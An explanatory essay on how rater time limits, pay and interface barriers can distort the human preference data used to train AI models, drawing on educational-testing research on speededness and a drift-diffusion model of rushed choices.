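# Time limits and interface barriers in human feedback for AI: whose judgments count

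## How human ratings train AI models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their AI models partly on human judgments. Raters (also called annotators or labellers) are people paid or asked to judge AI outputs. They compare or score a model's responses, and engineers use the results to change how the model responds. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal.

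Raters often work under time limits, and they work through an interface that a person with low vision, dyslexia or limited use of the hands may find slow or impossible to use. Researchers in educational testing have studied both problems in exams for decades. They use the term speededness for the extent to which a time limit alters a person's performance or answers. They address barriers with accommodations, which are changes in timing, format or setting meant to remove a barrier without changing what the test measures. Their evidence comes from test-takers, and how much of it holds for raters has been studied less.

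### From one choice to a trained model

A rater might see the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" and have three minutes on a timer to choose between two responses. Response A clearly describes Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater reads both and clicks A, and the next task loads.

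The prompt and responses are a teaching example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on the method. The timer is realistic, as Fortune (2023) reported deadlines as short as three minutes for contractors who audited the answers of Google's chatbot. Real pairs can be much harder to choose between than this one. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces two ChatGPT responses so close in content that a choice between them is mostly noise.

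The click becomes a record of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers the chosen response. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers reduced each answer to a win or a loss before training. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

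Engineers next train a reward model, a model that scores responses. It is usually a language model with one extra layer at the end, which turns a whole response into a single number. To connect numbers with clicks they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each response has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). If the strength is written as the exponential of a score r, so that the score can take any value, and top and bottom are divided by exp(r_A), the result is:

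P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

After the rater clicks, the software computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The push on the score difference equals the probability that the formula gave to the other choice, which is 0.27 after an expected click on A and 0.73 after an unexpected click on B. An accidental click on B therefore pushes the scores almost three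 times as hard as a considered vote for A.

Over many votes, the score difference settles where the formula's predicted probabilities match the share of raters who chose each response. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted difference is about 1. If 60 do, it is about 0.4. The score difference therefore reflects how consistently raters chose one response, and the formula can't distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that raters often missed.

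Engineers then use the scores to train the model that the public will use. In the simplest procedure, rejection sampling, that model generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and engineers train the model further on the best ones. Reinforcement learning is more elaborate. It adjusts the model to raise its average reward score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. No person has read most of the responses that a reward model scores, so any pattern in the raters' clicks, wanted or unwanted, can affect how the trained model responds to prompts that no rater saw.

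### Judgments without an answer key

The sky example is a preference comparison, a judgment of which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, and illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Even with factual prompts, both responses may be wrong, so the chosen one is not necessarily correct.

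A program can check correctness by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against its tests. Developers can also train a scoring model on these results, with each response labeled right or wrong, so that it outputs the probability that a response is correct. They can also build pairs of responses automatically, without a rater. For the instruction "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase", they generate one response with the lowercase requirement in the prompt and one without it, and mark the first as chosen.

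When a rating task has an answer key, an employer can measure the effect of a time limit by giving people less time and counting the extra mistakes. Without one, a hurried click on the worse poem looks exactly like a sincere preference for it. Researchers can still compare hurried ratings with unhurried ones, or one rater with another, but these comparisons measure agreement, and it is unclear what the agreement is about.

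Testing researchers would ask about the construct, the quality a test is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam is meant to measure arithmetic skill, not eyesight, but a pupil who cannot read the page will still score badly. Rating tasks also have constructs, and in the sky example the construct might be how well the response serves the person who asked. The rater's reading speed is not part of that construct, but it can still affect the click.

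The 2022 labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, are the closest thing to a public statement of a construct for preference comparisons. They contain pages of guidance on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI later deleted them, but Lambert hosts a recovered copy. Buyers and vendors of ratings normally keep such instructions private, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a time limit interferes with the construct or is part of it. A company that wanted first impressions, for example, would have a good reason to set a short limit.

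### Who does the rating in 2026

Much of the work still resembles the sky example. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Indian worker on the platform Outlier whose task was to analyse and compare two answers. Crowdworkers like this one get tasks through an online platform, without permanent employment.

Contracted generalists do similar work in larger, more organised projects. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Pay for this work can be low. The median wage was $15 an hour in *Ghost Workers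 in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

Specialists form a growing and better-paid tier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists training models at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Rates vary widely even within one field. On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for law, medicine and finance were $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform and $300 on the best, according to the job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

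Many of these specialists now write detailed criteria for good work instead of choosing between responses. AI companies pay for these criteria because software can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a project in which several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and long checklists, spending several hours on each task. Mercor, the company that hired them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

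Ordinary users also rate responses, mostly without thinking of it as work. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses side by side and asks which is better. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, choose between two responses or declare a tie. Other products have a thumbs-up button. Companies use these ratings to train models for some products and only to compare models for others.

AI has taken over a substantial part of this work, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Automatic checks supply much of the training signal in mathematics and code. For open-ended responses, developers can ask a language model to compare two answers and choose A, B or a tie. They can also give the model written principles or an expert's checklist to apply, so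 that people write the standard but no longer do the rating. AI judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, according to Lambert, but they cost less to set up and developers use them widely. Many teams new to the method skip human preference data altogether.

Some of what companies buy as human judgment is AI output. Cox spoke to contractors who had seen colleagues dismissed for using AI to do their rating, and to one who admitted using it this way.

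Human raters' time and access still matter. Human judgment has become scarcer in some places, and each judgment may count for more there. An AI judge may inherit the biases of the people whose ratings shaped it, and a checklist that one lawyer writes in a hurry may be used to score thousands of responses.

### Where time and the interface can affect the result

Recruitment can exclude people before they rate anything. Revature's 2026 job advertisement for an *Entry Level Super Rater* lists requirements that include working on a system-generated timer, typing frequently, using a keyboard and mouse continuously, and viewing a screen. Revature says it may make reasonable accommodations. According to the ifeng account, Mercor's applicants speak to an AI interviewer with their cameras on. This could rule out someone who is deaf or stammers unless the company offers an alternative.

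Raters spend part of their time on a task reading, listening or operating the interface rather than weighing the options. Psychologists call this non-decision time. Because it varies between raters, the same time limit leaves some of them less time to think. If one rater needs 80 seconds to read two responses and another needs 150 seconds to hear them through a screen reader, a three-minute timer leaves the first rater 100 seconds to judge them and the second rater 30 seconds.

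Time pressure can then affect the decision itself. In the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical model of choice, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and a hurried person may settle for less evidence. Raters do report time pressure. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers whose employers attached an "average estimated time" to tasks felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey did not measure their actual accuracy.

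The design of the screen affects which answers a rater can enter. A five-point scale with a middle option lets a rater call two responses equal, while an eight-point scale makes the rater favor one. Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect the way someone uses a model.

Sometimes a rater runs out of time before submitting an answer. In *digital boss*, a first-person account of AI-training work, Salomons (2026) describes tools that timed out and gave the task to someone else. The company still gets a rating, presumably from a faster person, and the data may contain no trace of the slower one.

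A quality filter discards submitted answers, or excludes raters, judged careless because of their speed, their consistency or their failure on attention checks. Employers have reason to want one, because a contractor told Cox of choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose. On the OpenAI projects, reviewers treat very quick completion as one possible sign that a contractor has used AI, though they are instructed to judge the overall pattern. Buyers also expect to throw out much of a new vendor's first batches because of poor quality. Each rule changes whose judgments remain, and an employer that combined a strict timer with a speed check would lose both slow and fast raters.

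In the last step, engineers combine the remaining votes into one set of scores. The standard formula gives each response a single score and has no term for who was judging. If seven raters prefer A and three prefer B, the fitted scores are the same whether the three were careless or had a need that the seven do not share. Lambert lists as an open question whether such disagreement is noise or signal. The answer depends partly on whether the three belong to the target population, the people whose judgments the ratings are supposed to represent.

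## When a time limit changes what is measured

If three raters out of ten choose the response that the others rejected, they may disagree with the others, or they may have run out of time. Testing researchers have the same problem with wrong answers, and have spent about a century trying to distinguish candidates who were slow from those who didn't know the answer.

In 1951 the psychometricians Cronbach and Warrington defined a completely unspeeded test as one where extra time would change nobody's standing. Daniel Jurich recounts this in a collection edited by Margolis and Feinberg, *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020). By analogy, a preference comparison is unspeeded if no rater would vote differently with more time. An employer could check this without knowing which response is better.

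### Speed tests and power tests

Harold Gulliksen distinguished speed tests from power tests in 1950. A pure speed test has a strict time limit and questions so easy that everyone could answer them correctly, so the score depends on how many a person gets through. A pure power test has no time limit and questions of varying difficulty, so the score depends on which ones a person can solve. Most real exams mix the two. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* uses "speeded" for tests that most people cannot finish but that examiners still score for correctness.

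In 1945, Davidson and Carroll measured working speed separately and found that it was largely independent of untimed performance, and that timed scores depended on both. Earlier psychologists had thought it harmless for a score to mix speed with ability, because they expected fast people and able people to be the same people. In 1923, Ruch and Koerth gave a US Army intelligence test to 122 people, who changed pencil color after the standard time and again after double that time, then worked for as long as they liked. Scores at the standard time correlated at 0.945 with final scores, so extra time hardly changed the ranking. But Davidson and Carroll pointed out that the final score includes the timed score, so the two would correlate highly in almost any case.

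Performance on a power test levels off once a person works slowly enough, so the test does not need unlimited time, as *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* explains. An experiment on the US medical licensing exam, which Harik, Feinberg and Clauser describe in Margolis and Feinberg, shows roughly where that happens. Each candidate had one hour to answer a randomly assigned number of questions, from 28 to 44. The ordinary exam had about 44. Performance on the questions that all groups shared improved as the number fell from 44 to 32, which raised the time per question from 82 to about 112 seconds. A further cut to 28 questions, or 129 seconds each, brought no gain.

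### Blank answers, guesses and rushed work

The oldest sign of speededness is a run of blank answers at the end of a test. In 1971 Stafford proposed measuring it by dividing the number of unreached questions by the total number of unreached and wrong answers. If a class leaves 60 questions blank at the end of a test and answers 240 wrongly, the quotient is 60/300, or 0.2, so a fifth of the lost marks come from questions that students didn't reach.

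A more popular rule of thumb, by Frances Swineford, treats a test as unspeeded if virtually all candidates reach three quarters of the questions and at least 80% reach the last one. Swineford admitted that the numbers were arbitrary, but testing organisations still use the rule, as Cintron notes in *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (2021).

Both measures fail when people guess. If the class above fills in its 60 blanks at random, with four options per question, it will get about 15 right and 45 wrong. Stafford's quotient drops to zero, although nobody had more time to think. Completion rates also depend on who has learned to guess. In a 1972 study of the US law school admission test by Evans and Reilly, 90% of candidates at regular centres answered the last question, against fewer than 70% at centres that mainly served Black students. Yet when Evans and Reilly shortened the test, the two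 groups' score gains did not differ significantly.

Computers let researchers look for guesses directly by recording the time spent on each question. In 1995 Schnipke examined the records of 7,218 people who took part of the Graduate Record Examination, a US admissions test for graduate school. About 97% or more reached three quarters of the questions, so by Swineford's rule the test seemed essentially unspeeded. But on a few questions, as many as 20% of candidates answered too fast to have considered the question, and their accuracy was close to chance.

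It is hard to decide how fast an answer must be to count as a guess. Suppose that 100 people answer the last question on a test, of whom 20 guess rapidly and 80 think about it. Twelve of the guessers take under ten seconds, but so do four of the people who think. A ten-second cut-off would flag 16 answers, of which 12, or 75%, are guesses, and would miss the other eight guesses.

A mixture model avoids a single cut-off by treating the data as a blend of two kinds of answer, each with its own typical times and its own chance of being right. *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data* gives a standard version. If π is the share of rapid guesses, s the chance that a considered answer is right and g the chance that a guess is right, then:

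share of correct answers = (1 − π) × s + π × g

With π = 0.2, s = 0.75 and g = 0.25, the share of correct answers is 0.65. It would have been 0.75 if everyone had considered the question, so the time limit reduced the number of correct answers by ten per hundred. In the full model, s rises with the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty, following the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses for differences in score. Analysts don't know π, s or g in advance, so they search for the values that make the recorded times and answers most probable, then calculate how likely each answer is to be a guess.

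Knowing whether an answer is correct helps a great deal with that last step. In the example, three of the 12 fast guesses will be right and nine wrong, while three of the four fast considered answers will be right and one wrong. A fast wrong answer therefore has a 90% chance of being a guess, and a fast right answer has a 50% chance. A preference comparison has no right answer, so the analyst can only assign every fast response the same 75% chance of being a guess.

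Like ratings, questionnaires about opinions and habits have no right answers, so they are a closer match than exams. In *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) adapted the exam methods to questionnaires and tested the result on an international questionnaire for school pupils. They avoid fixed time cut-offs because attentive and careless people overlap in speed, and they warn that deleting suspect answers can bias the results. Their approach may transfer only partly to ratings, because a questionnaire usually asks several questions about the same trait, which makes an odd answer stand out, while the successive pairs of responses a rater sees may be unrelated.

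People who guess rapidly tend to choose by the position of an option more than by its correctness, according to *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*. Hurried votes between two AI responses might therefore lean toward one side of the screen instead of cancelling out, and an employer could check for this by randomising the sides. The same person can also be careful on some questions and hasty on others. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* distinguishes models that classify whole people as fast or slow from models that classify individual answers. Models that classify individual answers seem a better fit for a rater who handles short AI responses comfortably but rushes long ones.

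Rushed work is much harder to detect than guessing. In the 44-question version of the medical exam, candidates got 71% right over the first 32 positions. By the last position, some had run out of time or were guessing, which alone would have lowered the figure to 67%, but it fell to 64%. Nearly half of the drop therefore came from candidates who were still trying to answer the questions but did worse on them. Candidates with longer sections also did worse on early questions, apparently because they hurried from the start.

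In a repeat of the experiment, candidates with 36 or 44 questions sped up noticeably near the end of the hour, while those with 28 or 32 did not. Harik and colleagues tentatively suggest that this change of pace could serve as a warning sign. It would be less useful for ratings, because a rater with a separate timer on each task may be equally rushed all day. The surest method is to randomly assign similar raters different time limits for the same pairs and see whether their votes differ. This would also help separate hurry from boredom, since both produce fast answers but a longer limit should reduce only hurry.

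### When speed belongs to the construct

Whether a test should favour faster people depends on what the test is for. A typing test should favour fast typists. But when handwriting speed affects marks in a history exam, the marks vary because of something the exam was not meant to measure, which is called construct-irrelevant variance.

Michael Kane, in Margolis and Feinberg, adds a category between speed tests and power tests. A pilot landing a plane or a lawyer deciding whether to object in court has to act in time, but acting even sooner is not better. A good test of such work uses the real deadline. Kane also notes that speed can be somewhat informative even in a power test, because a student who takes two hours to solve a quadratic equation is probably not using algebra.

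Kane classifies the errors a time limit causes by whom they affect. If a limit lowers everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, although too many people may miss a fixed pass mark. If it lowers one group's scores more than another's, it is a source of bias. It may also affect some individuals and not others, which examiners can rarely measure because most people take a test only once.

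A small error adds little to a larger one because independent errors combine by their squares. Adding an error of 1 to an error of 5 gives √(25 + 1), or about 5.1, an increase of only 2%. But Kane warns that this comparison understates the effect of time limits, which does not shrink as answers accumulate. In rating terms, suppose that 5 is the random error in one rater's vote and 1 is the effect of a timer on all raters alike. With 25 raters, the random error in their average falls to 1, while the timer's effect stays at 1 and now accounts for half of the squared error.

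A check for consistency would not reveal that a time limit has changed what a test measures. If some people are always slow, they will score low every time, which makes the test look more reliable. A rater who never finishes reading long responses could be just as consistent, and an employer might mistake the resulting votes for a stable preference.

### The dispute over timed tests

Gernsbacher, Soicher and Becker-Blease made the best-known case against time limits in 2020. They argued, according to Woolf's summary for teachers at McMaster University, that timed tests are less valid, reliable, inclusive and equitable than untimed ones, and that a test of knowledge should have no time limit. Gernsbacher also co-wrote a newer and more combative version, *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, 2026). It argues that medical exams should give everyone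 the longest extension now available to disabled candidates, typically double time. Its central evidence is that when all students have enough time, those who finish last do about as well as those who finish first.

They also cite an experiment on senior hospital doctors in training. All the doctors had the same time to diagnose a set of cases, but some saw signals suggesting that they were behind schedule. Those doctors made 37% more errors on average. This may be the most relevant result for raters, because it suggests that a visible clock can cause errors even when there is enough time. But the experiment tested diagnosis, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage for preference comparisons.

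Weiner and colleagues report one study with the opposite result, though they dismiss its scenario as implausible or at least rare. Seventy-five trainees had to imagine seeing 25 emergency patients in 30 minutes, and the faster trainees were more accurate. The scenario is rare in medicine, but 72 seconds per case is not so far from the three-minute deadlines that some chatbot raters reported in 2023.

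Defenders of time limits argue that a test should resemble what it predicts. In Education Next's *Support Builds For Making the SAT Untimed For Everyone*, the measurement professor Gregory Cizek argues that an admissions test should have a time limit because university students work to deadlines. The article also describes a 2004 study in which William Henderson found that the tightly timed law school admission test predicted results in timed exams fairly well but take-home exams and papers only weakly. This supports Cizek's point about prediction, but Henderson concluded that relying heavily on such tests rewards something with little connection to legal practice.

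Others doubt that more time makes much difference. Andrew Porter, a former president of the American Educational Research Association, says in Education Next's *Pencils Down?* that some students will use all the time they are given without doing any better. He was talking about US state tests, which already give nearly everyone enough time to finish. The medical exam results suggest that both sides can be right about different limits, since more time helped at 82 seconds a question but made no difference beyond about 112.

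Whether real-world deadlines justify a time limit on ratings depends on how people will use the AI model. Many users skim a chatbot's answers, so a company could argue that hurried raters predict their reactions better than patient ones do. But users know what they asked and why, while a rater has to work out a stranger's request before judging the answer, so a rater given the same amount of time as a user is more hurried. A user who skims a wrong answer may also like it at first and regret it later, so a company that cares about the later opinion has little reason to make its raters skim.

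One medical group found a sensible way to set a time limit when speed matters. The neuropsychologist Marla Shapiro told Education Next that the group surveyed practitioners to work out the longest a reasonable practitioner should need to review a case. The group used that as the limit for its clinical exam, with no exceptions, but allowed extra time on the written exam, which had little to do with practice.

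### How employers limit raters' time

Employers hurry raters in several ways, not all of which involve a countdown. The best source on the details is the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of US data workers and its 15 interviews.

The bluntest method is a hard time-out. A former worker on the platform Outlier described tasks with a limit of at most one hour, and workers who ran out of time were paid nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to make an AI model misbehave, and if they failed, they lost two hours' pay. An expired task is like an exam question that a student ran out of time to reach, except that if the task passes to another rater, no blank remains to show that the first one didn't finish.

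An "average estimated time" is less strict because raters can exceed it, but they expect to be penalized in some way if they do. One interviewee said that a manager of rating projects for Google had warned workers to get their times down or lose their jobs. In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those respondents often found the times too short for accurate work. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks for lack of time at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week. Skipping protects a rater's accuracy, but it leaves the slowest tasks to raters who are willing to rush them.

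An average time is an odd choice of limit because, even if it is accurate, a good share of careful work will take longer. It may also become inaccurate if a company recalculates it from people who are already hurrying to meet the previous limit. The estimate will then drift down without anyone deciding that the task has become easier. The medical group's approach, which starts from the slowest reasonable practitioner, avoids both problems.

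Pay can create the same pressure without a visible time limit. A rater for the vendor Telus said they were paid for five minutes to review a video, even if it took ten. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who takes ten minutes would earn $1.25, or $7.50 an hour. A flat price per task has the same effect, since every extra minute of care lowers the hourly rate.

Monitoring software can also penalise slow work, though less directly than a time limit. Salomons, who trained image models in 2025 and 2026, had to run a program that scored productivity by mouse movement. A score below 65% could restrict access to work. Salomons began moving the mouse while reading, and eventually stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or video. The tasks had not become shorter, but reading carefully without moving the mouse lowered the score. Better-paid specialists are monitored too. A copywriter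 in the 凤凰网 report on Mercor had to install monitoring software before starting work, although nothing in the report suggests that it hurried anyone.

Some raters save time by asking an AI model for answers, a shortcut that exam researchers rarely have to consider. Andrew Lauzon, a rater for the Google contractor GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted in the survey report that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Google's model, Gemini, instead of doing their own research. A rating made this way could look unhurried and well informed but add no independent human judgment.

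The survey is good evidence that these practices exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are. A union and an advocacy group ran it between April and July 2025, and found the 160 respondents through social media and worker networks. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, but the survey would have missed many people who had already left because they could not keep up. Sixty-nine percent of 160 is about 110 people, so "more than half" of them could be as few as 56. The respondents worked for 28 vendors in a wide range of jobs, including writing and content moderation, and only some of them compared AI responses. Some worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the subject of In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (2026).

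### Minutes allowed and minutes needed

Reported time limits vary widely. One Google rater in the survey did fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. In September 2025 The Guardian described a GlobalLogic worker who had to finish dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each. The extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes another rater at the company, whose limit was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time the rater had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each. These figures all come from workers' accounts, not from company records.

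Researchers have rarely measured how long a careful comparison takes. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged the time that annotators spent on pairs of long responses. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds, or almost seven minutes. When annotators also marked the good and bad passages, the total was 455 seconds, only 9% more, which suggests that they spent most of the time reading and thinking.

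Comparisons of this kind took 419 seconds on average, so a five-minute limit would cut the average one off two minutes early, and a three-minute limit would allow less than half the time. But the average comes from a handful of annotators, who had a source document to consult and worked on questions that the researchers had made deliberately difficult. The researchers also removed outliers to reduce the effect of breaks, which may have removed some slow but careful work. Annotators may also have taken longer than they needed. Porter's remark about students could apply to them, since some might have voted the same way after five minutes.

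Even at that pace, the raters agreed only moderately on which response was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So low agreement alone does not show that raters are rushed.

Some rating work seems very likely to be speeded, given how many raters skip tasks or say that they cannot do them accurately in the time. Measuring how often the time limit changes a vote would take an experiment like the medical one. A ten-minute limit may be ample for comparing two short replies but far too short for two reports that need fact-checking.

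### Emergency advice, long essays and a second language

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to help a choking child. The parent has seconds to read the answer, so one that puts the right steps in its fourth paragraph is a bad answer. A company might therefore have raters judge such answers quickly too, which would favour short, clear advice but also make errors easier to miss. One worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey described a response that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The worker knew this was completely false, but a rater without that knowledge would have needed time to look it up.

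The deadline here applies to the parent using the advice, not to the rater, who isn't treating the child. An employer could show the rater the response for a few seconds, ask what they would do first, and then let them take their time checking whether the advice is correct. In medicine, Weiner and colleagues would similarly keep time limits on simulated emergencies but not on written exams. However, a rater whose job is to stop bad advice before it reaches the parent does have a deadline.

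Ruth Colker, a law professor who campaigns against timed admissions tests, imagines two students who understand an article equally well, one of whom reads more slowly and has to guess at the last questions. That student's lower score would reflect reading speed rather than understanding. Shortening a rater's timer also affects slow readers more. Suppose two raters have to compare two 500-word responses, and one reads 200 words a minute and the other 100. Under the GlobalLogic rater's old 30-minute timer, they would have 25 and 20 minutes left to check and decide. Under the 15-minute timer, they would have 10 and 5. Halving the limit therefore removes 60% of the faster reader's time for judgment and 75% of the slower reader's.

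A slow reader's trouble with an essay is sometimes informative, because taking too long to read can be a flaw in the essay. But this holds only if the rater can finish both essays and mark one down for its length, since a rater who runs out of time partway through the second has not compared them.

Second-language readers are the hardest case, because whether language skill is part of what is being measured depends on the task. An employer has good reason to want fluent raters to judge whether English prose sounds natural, though they need not be fast. Fluency matters much less when raters are checking a calculation that happens to be explained in English. Exams offer little guidance here. Weiner and colleagues point out that candidates with English as a second language do not qualify for extra time unless they also have a disability.

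The people who will use the model also matter. On one Mercor project in the 凤凰网 report, workers judged a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. A good answer to a learner has to be one the learner can follow. A rater who reads English slowly may be more able than a fluent rater to notice when an answer is too hard to follow, but is also more likely to exceed the time limit.

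## How hurry changes the weight of a rater's vote

A rater who runs short of time can decide on less evidence, guess, or abandon the task. Each affects the pooled votes differently, and deciding on less evidence is the hardest to notice. If only some raters hurry, the pooled votes can favour the response that most raters like less, even if nobody guesses or drops out. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain what people choose and how long they take, shows why.

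### The parts of a decision

In the model, a rater comparing responses A and B keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The total also fluctuates because some of what the rater notices is misleading, such as a clumsy sentence in the better response. The rater chooses A if the total reaches +b and B if it reaches −b.

The preference strength, v, is the average rate at which the evidence total changes. It is positive for a rater who prefers A, negative for one who prefers B, and close to zero for one with little preference. The decision threshold, b, is the amount of evidence the rater gathers before choosing, so a hurried rater has a lower threshold than a careful one. Non-decision time, such as time spent reading, lengthens the recorded time but does not affect the choice.

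Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a version in which the wobble has a fixed size. The probability of choosing A is then:

P(choose A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv))

A rater with v = 0.8 and b = 1.5 chooses A about 92% of the time. If the same rater hurries and the threshold b falls to 0.5, the figure drops to 69%. The preference has not changed, but a short run of misleading evidence is now enough to reach the wrong threshold. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, so misleading evidence has more time to cancel out.

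Care is expensive in time. The average decision time, leaving out reading, is:

average time = b × (P(choose A) − P(choose B)) / v

This gives 1.56 units of time for the careful rater and 0.24 for the hurried one, where the length of a unit is arbitrary. Reaching 92% therefore takes more than six times as long as reaching 69%.

The formula for the choice has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with 2bv in place of the score difference r_A − r_B. A reward model fitted to one rater's votes would therefore learn the product of that rater's preference and threshold. Engineers who see only the votes cannot tell whether a large score difference comes from a strong preference or from a careful rater.

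The drift-diffusion model has a good record on fairly simple choices, and researchers have applied it to food, advertising and money. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 paper by Milosavljevic and colleagues, which found that the model could account for both accuracy and timing under high and low time pressure. Comparing two long AI responses is messier because people reread passages and look things up. The examples below show how a mechanism works but don't predict the size of its effect.

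### How a careful minority outvotes a hurried majority

Suppose that 40% of raters prefer A and 60% prefer B, all equally strongly, so that v is +0.8 for the first group and −0.8 for the second. A's supporters are careful, with b = 1.5. B's supporters are hurried, with b = 0.5. The first group votes for A 92% of the time and the second group 31% of the time, so the share of votes for A is:

0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.55

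A wins with about 55% of the votes, although most raters prefer B. If everyone had a threshold of 1.5, A would get about 42%. Other combinations give other results:

| Threshold of A's supporters (40% of raters) | Threshold of B's supporters (60% of raters) | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |

Hurried votes partly cancel each other. Among 100 careful raters, the response that group prefers wins by about 83 votes; among 100 hurried raters, the response that group prefers wins by 38. Each careful rater therefore shifts the combined result about 2.2 times as much as each hurried one. In a pool of 100, the 40 careful raters count as much as 88 hurried raters would, so they outweigh the 60 hurried raters who favor B. Those hurried raters would have to make up 69% of the pool for B to tie.

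Hurrying everyone equally does less harm. B still wins in the second row of the table, though by a smaller margin, and an employer could make up for the extra noise by collecting more votes. When only B's supporters hurry, more votes do not help, because A's share converges on 55%. The fitted score difference would be about +0.21 in favour of A, whereas equally careful raters would have produced −0.34, and engineers would train the public model in the wrong direction.

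An employer could create this situation unintentionally by using two vendors that supply raters from different countries and set different estimated times. A single timer could also create it if B's supporters read more slowly and lower their thresholds to finish. The stored votes would look the same as votes from a population that slightly prefers A.

The model may understate the harm hurry does, because it treats a hurried rater's errors as random. In the model, a low threshold never makes someone choose the less preferred response more than half the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point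 scale. Their main concern is raters who have no settled opinion, not raters who lack time. But if hurried votes also lean one way, hurrying everyone equally could still change the winner.

### Guessing or dropping out at a deadline

Raters can finish early by setting a low threshold for the evidence they need before choosing. A hard deadline instead stops raters whose evidence has not yet reached either threshold, leaving them to guess or let the task expire.

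In the model, the choice of a rater with a given preference and threshold is statistically independent of the time taken, so the rater's quick votes are no better or worse than the slow ones. Cutting off the slow votes therefore leaves that rater's pattern of choices unchanged. A deadline distorts the pool only by making raters guess or by cutting off some raters more often than others.

In this example, the 40% and 60% groups are the same as before, but all the raters are careful, and one unit of time is a minute. The timer allows three minutes, and everyone needs 80 seconds to read the responses, which leaves 100 seconds to decide. About 66% of raters in each group reach a decision. If the rest guess, the share for A rises from 42% to 45%. If they drop out, the share stays at 42%, but the employer loses a third of the votes.

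Now suppose that B's supporters use screen readers and, like the rater in the earlier example, have 30 seconds left to decide. Only about 11% of them decide in time. If everyone who runs out of time guesses, A gets 58% of the votes, because the guesses pull the result toward an even split. If they drop out instead, A gets 75%, and the data looks clean because the remaining votes were all made carefully, even though most came from A's supporters.

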